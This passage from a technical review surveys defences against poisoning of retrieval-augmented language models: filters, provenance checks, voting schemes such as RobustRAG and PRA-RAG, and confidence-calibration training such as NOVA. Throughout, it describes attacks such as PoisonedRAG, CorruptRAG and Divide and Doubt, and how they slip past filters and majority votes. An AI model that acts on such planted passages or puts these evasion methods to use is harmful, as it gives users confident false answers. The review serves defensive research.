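Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and found that 12 didn't include a false-alarm rate for the threshold used. They measured some of these rates themselves on general, medical, financial and legal documents, using a desktop processor.

| Filter | What it looks for | Genuine passages removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
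| Perplexity | unlikely wording | 0.3% | 0.5 s |
| Duplicate removal | near-identical passages | 3.9% | under 0.001 s |
| RAGDefender | clusters and shared terms | 5.7% | 0.02 s |
| RAGuard | uneven predictability, similarity to the question | 9.8% | 0.5 s |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | tight groups | 24.4% | 0.1 s |
| Contradiction check | passages that contradict others | 42.0% | 7.3 s |

A low rate means little by itself. The perplexity filter has the lowest rate here, but it missed every PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions.

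A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch planted passages either. The researchers trained a filter of their own that at first missed none of the planted medical passages. After they edited those passages without changing the false claims, the filter still usually scored planted passages above genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.95, but 99% of the planted passages fell below its existing threshold and were missed. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the misses to 32%. An operator would need new examples of planted text to know where to set it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, likewise finds that reported thresholds and error rates rarely carry over from one setting to another.

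Screens also do worse against attackers who know about them. A layered defence in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cut attack success from 79% to 1% in an ordinary test. Against an informed attacker, attack success was 62% with the defence and 56% without it.

### Where a passage came from

All the tests so far judge a passage by its text, which the attacker writes. A system can also check provenance, the record of who supplied a document, when, and with what permission. It can refuse documents from unapproved sources when it builds the index, or rank passages from less trusted sources lower when it retrieves them. These checks don't depend on how fluent a false passage is or how many the attacker plants.

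The system that admits a document has to record its source, because attacks such as AuthChain write false dates and endorsements into the passage itself. Kumar and Sahaym's design therefore ties each document to a source identifier on entry and gives the filter no access to any claims in the document about itself.

Only four of the 56 defence papers surveyed by Xu and colleagues describe defences that act mainly on the corpus, and two of those defences trace planted passages after they have done damage. The other two are D-RAG, which keeps decentralised records of provenance and access rights, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from document to answer. Access controls are more common, but most protect confidentiality. AC-RAG, for example, restricts which documents each user may retrieve, but this does nothing about a false document that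 everyone may read. To prevent poisoning, access controls need to restrict who can write to the corpus.

There is some evidence that checking provenance helps in a closed collection. In He's building-regulations system, confidence was a worse guide to accuracy when the filter for unapproved documents was off. Kumar and Sahaym also let their filter adjust for each source's record, but they don't count this as a detection result because the source labels in their data revealed which documents were planted. A real attacker might work inside an approved source or take over an account, but Kumar and Sahaym's filter is not meant to catch false documents with legitimate provenance.

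Provenance is harder to establish on the open web. A search index can identify a page as belonging to Reddit or Wikipedia, but dozens of people may have written that page, and some of the text may be only hours old. The Cornell Tech attack relied on this. Excluding such sites would also remove their genuine content. Provenance is probably most useful to a company that controls its own files, because it can require a named author and an approval for every document.

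### Suspicion and abstention

Filtering passages does not make the model more cautious. If a filter catches the Wembley passage, the model answers from the rest of the prompt, but if the filter misses it, the model answers "Wembley" as confidently as it would without a filter. Mohanty and colleagues had three models from different companies answer from the same passages. Agreement among the models reached 0.96 while attack success approached 99%, so a system that treated agreement as confidence would have released those answers.

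Most filters compute information that could help the answering model, then discard it. GuardRAG scores every large enough cluster, uses the scores to choose one for deletion, and passes none of this information to the answering model. The usual way of judging defences doesn't encourage passing it on. Zhou and colleagues define the goal as the lowest attack success rate that keeps accuracy above a set level, and warn that a model could avoid attacks by refusing too many questions. That is a fair worry, but by this measure "I don't know" lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

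A few systems do connect the two. The closest is SABER, from *Trust or Abstain?* (2026). It uses two small classifiers, called probes, to score the reliability of the model's own knowledge and of the retrieved text, and it abstains if both scores are low. Its evaluation gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives none for abstaining, so abstaining can improve the score. But if the model can't answer a question from memory and the second probe trusts a well-written falsehood, SABER would still answer.

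*Cordon-MAS* (2026) screens individual claims. One model turns the passages into short factual statements, each with its source. Another gives a high risk score to any statement that has little support from other documents but would greatly change the answer if removed. A gate then checks whether the approved statements are enough to answer the question, and the model that writes the answer receives only those statements. This rule should flag a lone Wembley claim as risky, but it might not flag a claim repeated in five planted documents that support each other.

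Kumar and Sahaym's filter has three outcomes for each passage: pass, escalate or block. It sets its threshold from the harm a mistake would do. If letting in a planted passage is *ρ* times as bad as losing a genuine one, the threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

so with *ρ* = 9 the filter acts on any passage with more than a 10% chance of being planted. In 12 of the 26 combinations they tried, the rule changed no decisions, because nearly all the scores were already close to 0 or 1. The escalation also concerns the passage, and leaves the confidence of the final answer alone.

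A suspicion score could adjust that confidence directly. The following rule is an illustration, not a published method. Let *s* be the probability that the passages behind an answer are planted, *c* the model's confidence, and *b* the chance that the answer is right even so. The adjusted confidence is

$$c' = (1-s)\,c + s\,b.$$

Suppose the model gives the false answer "Wembley" with a confidence of 0.95, and *b* is 0.1. A suspicion of 0.4 would get past a filter that blocks at 0.5, but it lowers the adjusted confidence to 0.61, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would abstain. However, the rule depends on an accurate suspicion score. A single fluent poisoned passage might get a suspicion of only 0.02, in which case the adjusted confidence would be 0.93 and the system would give the false answer.

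## Comparing answers across passages and with the model's own knowledge

Filters screen passages by their text or source. A system can also compare the answers the model gives from different passages, or its answers with and without retrieval. Either comparison can expose a planted passage even if its text looks normal.

### Five passages, five votes

Suppose the retriever returns five passages about Manchester United's stadium, where the genuine ones name Old Trafford and the planted ones name Wembley. The system asks the model for the stadium's name once per passage, showing it only that passage, and returns the most common answer.

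| Planted passages | Votes (Old Trafford / Wembley) | Winner | Winner's share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 0 | Old Trafford | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 / 1 | Old Trafford | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 / 2 | Old Trafford | 60% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | Wembley | 60% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 / 4 | Wembley | 80% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 / 5 | Wembley | 100% | 0 |

One planted passage loses the vote 4 to 1, but three win it. Five produce a unanimous false answer with zero entropy, the most certain result the system can give. A system that abstained whenever the winner had less than 80% of the votes would decline to answer with two or three planted passages, but would confidently answer "Wembley" with four or five.

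PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, so at *k* = 5 it can take every vote. At *k* = 10, those five would at best tie with the five genuine passages if all the genuine ones contained the answer. However, *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) fetched ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the correct answer. If only three of ten passages support Old Trafford, three planted ones are enough for a tie.

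Voting helps most against attacks that plant a single passage, such as CorruptRAG, and these are the attacks that clustering filters work worst against. When the model reads a CorruptRAG passage alone, it may well answer "Wembley", but the passage's claim that other sources are out of date can't change how the model reads the other four passages.

### How RobustRAG combines the answers

Counting votes is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, because "Old Trafford" and "They play at Old Trafford" are the same answer in different words. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a system designed to handle this problem. It splits the *k* retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage each, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers so that no single one has much influence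 on the result. If the model finds nothing relevant in a group, it replies "I don't know" and the system ignores that reply.

One version of RobustRAG combines keywords. It extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts each of them once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself. It then keeps the keywords that appear in at least *μ* answers:

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\, \beta),$$

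where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Finally, the model answers the question from the surviving keywords alone, without seeing any passages.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set *α* to 0.2 and *β* to 3. If nine of ten passages lead to "Old Trafford" and one to "Wembley", the threshold is 2 and "Wembley" drops out. With five answers, the threshold is 1, so a single vote keeps "Wembley" on the list. The model then receives both names in alphabetical order, without their vote counts, and has to choose between them.

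In the other version, the model computes the probability of every next token from each group separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. Suppose four genuine passages each give "Old" a probability of 0.9 and "Wembley" 0.1, while a planted one gives "Wembley" a probability of 1. "Old" then wins by 3.6 to 1.4. A passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, however persuasive it is. If the leading token is ahead by no more than a margin *η*, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without retrieval. For short answers *η* is zero, so this only happens in a tie.

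### What the certificate guarantees

Most defences report how they did against particular attacks, and a better attack may defeat them. RobustRAG comes with a certificate that covers every possible attack within a limit. The attacker can plant up to *k*′ passages with any content, at any rank, and can know the question, the defence and the model's weights. If *M*(*r*, *a*) scores a reply *r* against the correct answer *a*, the certified score is the largest *τ* for which

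$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every reply } r' \text{ that } k' \text{ planted passages could cause.}$$

For questions with short answers, *τ* is 1 if the reply is always correct and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of *τ* over a set of questions.

The calculation starts from unpoisoned passages. An attacker who adds *k*′ passages pushes out the *k*′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top *k* − *k*′ remain. In a simple vote, the certificate holds if the winner among the remaining passages leads by more than *k*′, because the attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. Suppose all five stadium passages name Old Trafford. If the attacker adds two, the three remaining genuine votes outnumber them and the certificate holds. If the attacker adds three, only two genuine votes remain and it fails.

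For keywords, the calculation has to cover every list the attacker could produce. Some keywords have enough genuine votes to survive regardless, and some would be dropped even with *k*′ extra votes. The attacker can decide whether each of the remaining keywords survives. The program generates an answer for every possible combination of these remaining keywords and takes the worst. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it stops and counts the question as uncertified. For token probabilities with *η* = 0, the leading token has to be ahead by more than *k*′ at every step.

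The guarantee holds only if genuine passages that support the right answer outnumber the planted ones, so it cannot cover an attacker who controls half of the retrieved passages. With ten retrieved passages, certified accuracy on multiple-choice news questions was still above 50% for three planted passages. On short-answer questions, it fell to zero for five planted passages.

The certificate can't warn an operator about a particular answer, because computing it requires unpoisoned passages and the correct answer, and a live system has neither. An operator could apply similar reasoning to a live vote, however. If at most *k*′ of the passages are planted and the winner leads by more than *k*′, the genuine passages alone would have chosen the same winner. But the operator has to assume a value for *k*′ and can't check it from the votes. If the operator assumes two and the attacker has planted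 five, a 5–0 vote for Wembley passes the test.

### Certified and measured accuracy

These results are for the keyword version of RobustRAG, with ten Google results per question and one planted passage. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news. The planted passage contained text written with the PoisonedRAG method, repeated ten times. Arrows show the change from an ordinary system to RobustRAG.

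| Model and question set | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 69% → 71% | 38% | 16% → 72% | 80% → 15% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 61% → 64% | 34% | 9% → 64% | 76% → 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57% → 56% | 31% | 33% → 55% | 38% → 9% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65% → 56% | 38% | 52% → 52% | 32% → 5% |
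| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59% → 54% | 37% | 52% → 53% | 14% → 5% |

Certified accuracy is much lower than measured accuracy because it counts a question as wrong if any possible planted text could make the model answer it incorrectly. For Mistral on RealtimeQA, the worst possible attack would leave accuracy between 38% and 72%. Each set has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

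The defence helped the two small open models a great deal. It barely improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, although GPT-3.5 gave far fewer of the attacker's answers. On RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 got as many questions right under attack without the defence as with it, and the defence lowered its accuracy by nine points when there was no attack.

Long answers lose more quality. When Mistral wrote short biographies from unpoisoned passages, its score fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 with keywords, and to 71 with the more lenient setting for token probabilities. Putting more passages in each group can recover some of the loss, because the model sees more text at a time. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed Mistral's seven-point loss with token probabilities. But ten passages make only four such groups, so one planted passage affects a quarter of the votes, and certified accuracy falls. RobustRAG also takes 1.2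 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

Certified accuracy is also lower against an attacker who edits pages the system already retrieves, a case the Cornell Tech researchers simulated. This attacker can replace any genuine passage, including the most useful one, whereas an added passage displaces only the lowest-ranked one. For Mistral with keywords, certified accuracy dropped from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions.

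Reading passages separately should reduce accuracy most on questions that combine facts from several passages, a case Xiang and colleagues left to future work. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA with three small models. On unpoisoned passages, accuracy fell from 71–76% to 55–57%.

### Letting the model read the passages that agree

A system can also use the separate answers only to select passages, which the model then reads together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph with one point per passage and a line between any two passages whose separate answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages.

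This method avoids most of RobustRAG's losses. With GPT-4o-mini and ten unpoisoned passages, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 66%, compared with 67% for an ordinary system and 60% for RobustRAG. Its biographies scored 80, compared with 81 for the ordinary system and 61 for RobustRAG. The main attack tests planted instructions in passages rather than false claims. When one such passage was ranked first, the method raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 31% to 60%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims.

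Their guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. With a perfect contradiction detector, the method keeps exactly the genuine passages if they are in the majority. With an imperfect detector, the theorem applies only when the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. Even then, the probability of excluding every planted passage approaches 1 only as the number of passages grows.

Breaking ties by rank makes sense for web search, where an attacker must first get past defences that search engines have built over two decades. It makes less sense for a company's own retriever, because PoisonedRAG passages are written to rank highly there. Xiang and colleagues decided against using rank or date as evidence because attackers can manipulate both.

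Quan and colleagues' RAGSentinel doesn't need separate answers. A small encoder reads the question with each passage, and the system records how the passage changes the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average change, finds a central point among what is left, and keeps at most half of the passages, choosing those nearest to that point. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. Astute RAG and TrustRAG also draw on the model's own knowledge. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack and attack success, in percent.

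| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 / 56 / 38 | 76 / 43 / 51 | 86 / 60 / 32 |
| RobustRAG | 67 / 68 / 6 | 55 / 64 / 23 | 79 / 80 / 6 |
| RAGSentinel | 71 / 68 / 3 | 61 / 60 / 6 | 72 / 71 / 5 |
| Astute RAG | 80 / 71 / 14 | 71 / 69 / 19 | 87 / 82 / 14 |
| TrustRAG | 81 / 80 / 9 | 71 / 67 / 19 | 89 / 89 / 8 |

RAGSentinel let through the fewest false answers, but it lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on unpoisoned passages, and both methods that use the model's knowledge gave more correct answers under attack. Quan and colleagues' results suggest that the method mostly detects disagreement with the majority, although they describe the change in the encoder's state as a trace left by a false claim. With Mistral, attack success exceeded accuracy once about four of the ten passages were planted, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%.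 Quan and colleagues also warn that a filtering mistake can leave the user with a confidently wrong answer and no visible sign of failure.

### PRA-RAG

*PRA-RAG*, which Tan, Zheng and colleagues described in July 2026, looks for agreement among small sets of passages. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and represents each set by its passages' embeddings. It then finds the set that lies closest to more than half of the others. The model receives a weighted average of these three passages' embeddings instead of their text, and passages closer to the question count for more. The GPT models only accept text, so Tan and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to turn the average into words for them.

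The method relies on sets without any planted passage being in the majority. With *K* retrieved passages, *ε* planted ones and sets of size *n*, that means

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

If one of the eight passages is planted, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but if two are planted, only 20 are clean and the condition fails. A simple vote over all eight passages could withstand three planted ones if every genuine passage contained the answer.

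The main tests used one planted passage. With Mistral 7B and PoisonedRAG text, the results were:

| | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 46% | 18% | 48% |
| Attack success, RobustRAG | 9% | 12% | 24% |
| Attack success, PRA-RAG | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Accuracy under attack, RobustRAG | 66% | 66% | 56% |
| Accuracy under attack, PRA-RAG | 62% | 63% | 37% |

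PRA-RAG nearly eliminated the attacker's answers but got fewer questions right than RobustRAG, especially on HotpotQA. RobustRAG showed no loss on unpoisoned HotpotQA passages in these tests, but the undefended system scored only 55%, compared with 73% for the same model in the RAGSentinel tests. Against PRA-RAG, the CorruptRAG attack succeeded on at most 6% of questions across six models, including GPT-5-mini. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per answer, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With 16 passages, PRA-RAG took over a minute, or about 11 seconds if it examined only a random sample of 200 sets.

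PRA-RAG is provably robust only in the sense that there is a limit on the angle by which planted passages can turn the averaged embedding. The proof does not guarantee that the answer is correct. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians (70°) with Mistral and 1.74 radians (100°) with another small model, Vicuna 7B. Two embeddings at 90° have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit of this size leaves room for a completely different meaning.

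### Answers with and without retrieval

Comparing passages can't help once planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones. The answer the model gives without retrieval may still be right, because nothing planted in the retrieval corpus can affect it.

Suppose the model answers "Old Trafford" without retrieval at a confidence of 0.95, and "Wembley" with retrieval at 0.97. A system that checks only the final score would return "Wembley". A system that compares the two answers would also detect that retrieval changed a high-confidence answer, which is a warning sign. If the closed-book confidence had been 0.3, the switch would be unremarkable, since retrieval is meant to supply missing facts. The warning is therefore only as reliable as the closed-book score, and in the earlier experiment on coordinated poisoning, that score was a poor guide to what the model knew.

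Ordinary code can make this comparison, which is safer than relying on the model to mention a conflict. Luo and colleagues found that every model they tested was much more likely to flag a conflict when it kept its own answer than when it switched to the document's, which is when the user most needs a warning.

Astute RAG goes further and has the model weigh its own knowledge against the retrieved passages. The model first writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then receives that passage together with the retrieved ones, each labelled as memory or external. It groups the passages that agree, sets aside irrelevant ones, proposes an answer and a confidence level for each group, and picks the most reliable answer. In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Its own passage named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved documents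 named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

With ordinary Google results, Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 53.7% to 59.2%. In a harsher test where none of the five passages helped, ordinary retrieval left Claude more than 50 points below its closed-book accuracy, while Astute RAG nearly matched it. Wang and colleagues tested natural search errors, not planted passages. The comparison by Quan and colleagues partly fills that gap, reporting attack success of 14% to 19% with one planted passage.

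TrustRAG's results also suggest that the model's knowledge helps. With a single planted passage, attack success was about 50% after the clustering stage alone, but 8% to 19% for the complete system in the table above. These figures come from two studies that retrieved different numbers of passages, so the model's knowledge may not explain all the difference.

Astute RAG is vulnerable because the model still reads all the passages together, including the attacker's. When Shen and colleagues planted instructions in the top-ranked passage, accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 66% to 3% with Llama 3.2 3B and from 60% to 45% with GPT-4o-mini. Astute RAG relies on prompts alone, whereas *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains the model to fall back on its own knowledge.

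### Updates look like falsehoods

Comparing a model's closed-book and open-book answers can show that they disagree, but not which one is out of date or false. A true report that Manchester United had moved would change the model's answer from "Old Trafford" just as the planted passage does.

Disagreements are common even without an attacker. For 19.2% of questions in the data Wang and colleagues collected, either Claude's closed-book answer or its retrieved answer was right, but not both. The closed-book answer was right in 47.4% of those cases and the retrieved answer in 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would be little better than chance. Astute RAG chose correctly about 80% of the time because it also takes into account how many passages support each answer and how thorough they are, both of which an attacker can influence.

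Distrusting passages can make answers worse when the passages are true. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) scored methods by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. These are its results for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The misleading passages pointed to the wrong person or thing, and the last column also includes incomplete and conflicting passages.

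| Method | Correct passages | Misleading passages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 70.5 | −63.9 | 22.6 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.7 |
| The paper's own method | 64.3 | 17.9 | 45.3 |

Astute RAG avoided most of the damage from misleading passages but lost 30 points on correct ones, so overall it did no better than ordinary reading. The paper's own method uses a prior to weigh the passages against the model's knowledge, while the others follow a fixed rule. It lost only six points on correct passages. The right balance presumably depends on how often passages are false, which an attacker can change.

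When the model doesn't know the answer, it has nothing useful to compare a passage with. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a small model could produce neither the true nor the false answer from memory for 1,131 of 1,386 test questions, or 82%. It knew the true answer to only 175. *When Context Misleads* (2026) notes that a model can recover from a misleading passage only if it can recall the right answer, so its closed-book accuracy limits how often it can correct the passage from memory. Across the models tested, that accuracy was 73% to 93% on one set of altered facts and 39% to 61% on another. An attacker can avoid this check by targeting obscure subjects, where the live experiments on search tools also succeeded most easily.

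How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the system does with flagged answers. Suppose it answers 10,000 questions, and the model has a confident closed-book answer to 4,000 of them. For 80 of these, the facts have changed since training, and for four, an attacker has planted a false passage. If the model always follows the passage and makes no other mistakes, the comparison flags 84 answers. Reverting to the closed-book answer every time would correct four answers and make 80 correct ones wrong. Only checking the flagged answers further would add 84 checks, fewer than one per hundred questions.

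### Searching a second, independent source

One way to check a flagged answer is to search other sources. A real move to a new stadium would soon appear on the club's website, in the league's records and in many newspapers, but a planted claim appears only where the attacker, or someone the attacker has fooled, has written it.

Suppose the system sends the 84 flagged questions to a second collection that the attacker can't write to, and that this collection covers 90% of the recent changes. The search confirms 72 of the 80 true updates and none of the four false answers. Of the 12 answers still flagged, a third are false, compared with 5% before the second search. The system could withhold all 12, but eight of them are correct. If the attacker has also written to the second collection, the search would confirm the false answers and make them look better supported than before.

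The closest evidence is the earlier experiment with AI agents, in which an independent source helped much more than a second model. The faults in that experiment were accidental, so it doesn't show how well adding an independent source would work against someone who tries to poison both sources.

Whether sources are independent depends mainly on who can write to each one. Two search engines that have indexed the same page can both return the planted passage. Counting websites isn't enough either, because the posts that the Fudan researchers bought from a marketing firm would count as five sources in agreement. Honest publishers can also repeat each other, so a newspaper that took the stadium's name from a poisoned encyclopedia entry adds no evidence.

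The same reasoning applies to voting. RobustRAG groups passages that are next to each other in the ranking. Grouping them by publisher would give someone who controls a single site only one vote, however many pages the site has. Xiang and colleagues didn't test this grouping, and it wouldn't stop an attacker with accounts on many sites.

The second search should also repeat the original question without the suspect answer, since including that answer would favour the planted passage.

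Sources that are hard for outsiders to edit also tend to change slowly. An official register or an edited reference work may keep listing Old Trafford for weeks after a real move, and during that time a true report of the new ground would look planted. An operator could reduce this problem by choosing a second source that suits the question. For a stadium, the league's records would be a good choice, because the league has to know where matches take place and outsiders can't edit its list. Many questions have no such authoritative source, and for those the system may have to report the disagreement or decline to answer.

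## Training models to lower confidence when passages conflict, and what caution costs

Training a model to state lower confidence when its passages disagree might make the model itself more cautious, whereas comparing answers or searching a second source only adds steps around it. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models this way, using about 2,000 examples. When they tested the trained models on contradictions, they always kept a correct passage in the prompt, but a successful attack may push that passage out. They ran their only contradiction test without a correct passage on a model that hadn't received this training.

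### Stated confidence before training

Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two DeepSeek reasoning models of similar size. They gave each model three Wikipedia passages per question and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, StrategyQA and Bamboogle, a set of 150 two-step questions.

The expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the four sets, was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every combination of model and retriever. It ranged from 0.17–0.27 on StrategyQA to 0.57–0.76 on Bamboogle. These figures don't show that retrieval harms calibration, since with a simpler prompt, average ECE was 0.54 to 0.68 without passages and 0.42 to 0.55 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that related text helps a model detect gaps in its knowledge, but the models may simply have been right more often.

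The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading and unhelpful passages to see which ones cause the problem. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets, with ranges covering different positions of the correct passage in the prompt.

| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| One correct, two on the topic but without the answer | 0.14–0.15 | 0.57–0.59 |
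| One correct, two unrelated | 0.16 | 0.53–0.56 |
| One correct, two contradicting it | 0.45–0.53 | 0.43–0.60 |
| Only unrelated | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Only false | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The researchers plotted the model's average stated confidence on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. It hardly changed when they added two contradicting passages to the correct one, even though the model was wrong more often. Unhelpful passages even raised its confidence slightly.

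The last row comes closest to a successful attack. An AUROC of 0.42 means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. When all the passages were unrelated, Llama's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its answers were right.

### Three rules for reading passages

Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for how a model should respond. Let *f*(*q*, *P*) be the answer and confidence that the model gives to question *q* after reading passages *P*. If the passages include a false one, the model should respond as if it had read nothing:

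$$f(q,P) \approx f(q,\varnothing).$$

It should do the same if no passage supports the correct answer. Irrelevant passages should make no difference, so removing them should leave the response unchanged:

$$f(q,P) \approx f(q,\,P \setminus P_{\mathrm{irr}}).$$

A model can't apply these rules directly, because it doesn't know which passages are false. The prompt therefore has the model label each passage by whether it states an answer, true or not, and then check whether the stated answers agree. The instructions apply to the stadium question as follows.

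| Stadiums named in the passages | What the model should use | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford in one, Wembley in another | its own knowledge | Old Trafford, if it knows |
| None | its own knowledge | Old Trafford, if it knows |
| Wembley in one, none in the others | that passage | Wembley |
| Wembley in all three | the passages | Wembley |

The attacker succeeds in the last two cases. A single planted passage produces the first of these whenever the genuine passages don't mention the answer, which often happens with obscure subjects. PoisonedRAG produces the second, since it can fill every retrieved place with the same claim.

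Attackers can also design passages to target systems that look for conflict. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted passages that support one false answer in different styles, along with one that casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. Their attack outperformed earlier attacks by the widest margin against defences that look for clusters or contradictions. They didn't test it on NOVA.

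### How NOVA makes its training examples

The training questions came from HotpotQA. Some prompts paired the correct passage with at least one that contradicted it, some paired it with unhelpful passages, and some held only unhelpful passages. Each model wrote 16 responses per question, 96,000 in all, labelling the passages before answering.

The researchers discarded responses that mislabelled a passage or skipped the rules. For each question they kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. After balancing the three kinds of prompt, they had 1,945 examples for each model. No stronger model wrote any of the responses, though Gemini wrote the misleading passages.

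Every training prompt that contained false passages also contained the correct one, so the models were not trained to lower their confidence when all the passages support the same falsehood.

### Results in and out of domain

The table compares each model with a simple prompt before training and with NOVA afterwards, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Change in accuracy |
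|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.75 | about −5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 → 0.26 | 0.73 → 0.77 | +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.68 | +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.34 | 0.65 → 0.72 | +1.7 points |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 10.9% in domain and 8.0% out of domain. Both are absolute reductions in ECE, so the first means that average ECE fell by 0.109, from 0.405 to 0.296. The labels are also confusing. The "in-domain" figure covers all four question sets, although the training questions came only from HotpotQA. The "out-of-domain" figure covers Natural Questions and Bamboogle, with five passages per question instead of three.

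The results with ordinary retrieved passages are better evidence that the training generalises. With these passages, average ECE fell by 0.146 with one retriever and 0.191 with the other, more than it did with the generated passages.

When the researchers put the rules in the prompt without training the models, average ECE fell to 0.35, a drop about half as large as NOVA's. But AUROC fell for three of the four models, meaning their confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on the answers and confidence scores without the reasoning about passages left average ECE at 0.41.

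After training, all four models still had an average ECE above 0.25 in the main test, a level Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions with short answers.

### Rewarding confidence that matches correctness

NOVA's models learn to imitate selected responses. Reinforcement learning instead scores a model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with five Wikipedia passages and 32 attempts per question.

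If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the average probability of the answer's tokens, the reward for answering is

$$r = 2y - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2.$$

A right answer earns up to 1 point, and a wrong one loses at least 1. The last term, based on the Brier score, penalizes confidence that doesn't match the result. The right answer, "Old Trafford", earns 0.999 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.875 at 0.5. Wrong answers lose more as confidence rises, so "Wembley" scores −1.125 at 0.5 and −1.45 at 0.95.

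The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. From the right and wrong answers among them, the method calculates the probability *q* that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half. The reward is then

$$r_{\mathrm{abs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1).$$

If one of the model's four answers was right, *q* is 0.81 and abstaining receives a reward of 0.31. If three were right, abstaining receives a penalty of 0.31. Training therefore encourages the model to decline questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

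CalibraRL lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.24, averaged over two models and three question sets, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 30.8% reduction. The absolute drop of 0.107 is almost the same as NOVA's 0.109, although the two studies used different questions and measured different kinds of confidence. CalibraRL's figure covers only the questions that a model answered. Training can make a model decline more questions, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the hardest ones.

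Zhang and colleagues didn't test planted falsehoods, and the improvement may not hold against such passages. CalibraRL measures confidence by average token probability, and Ren and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG passages raise that score.

Researchers could add planted passages to the training data, where a confident wrong answer such as "Wembley" would incur the largest penalty. But if the model can't tell these passages from genuine ones, it can only learn to be less confident everywhere. Suppose the model answers correctly 95% of the time with genuine passages and never with planted ones, and that a tenth of the training prompts are poisoned. A calibrated model would then state about 86% confidence on every question, which would be too low for questions with genuine passages and far too high for poisoned ones.

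Other methods train confidence or abstention separately. *TruthRL* (2025) scores a right answer +1, a wrong answer -1 and an abstention 0. It contrasts this with SaySelf, which trains a model to explain its confidence, and RewardingDoubt, which rewards stated confidence that matches correctness. Liu and colleagues point out that work such as SaySelf covers closed-book answers and omits the uncertainty that passages add. Earlier attempts to fine-tune models to abstain when the context was insufficient had unstable results.

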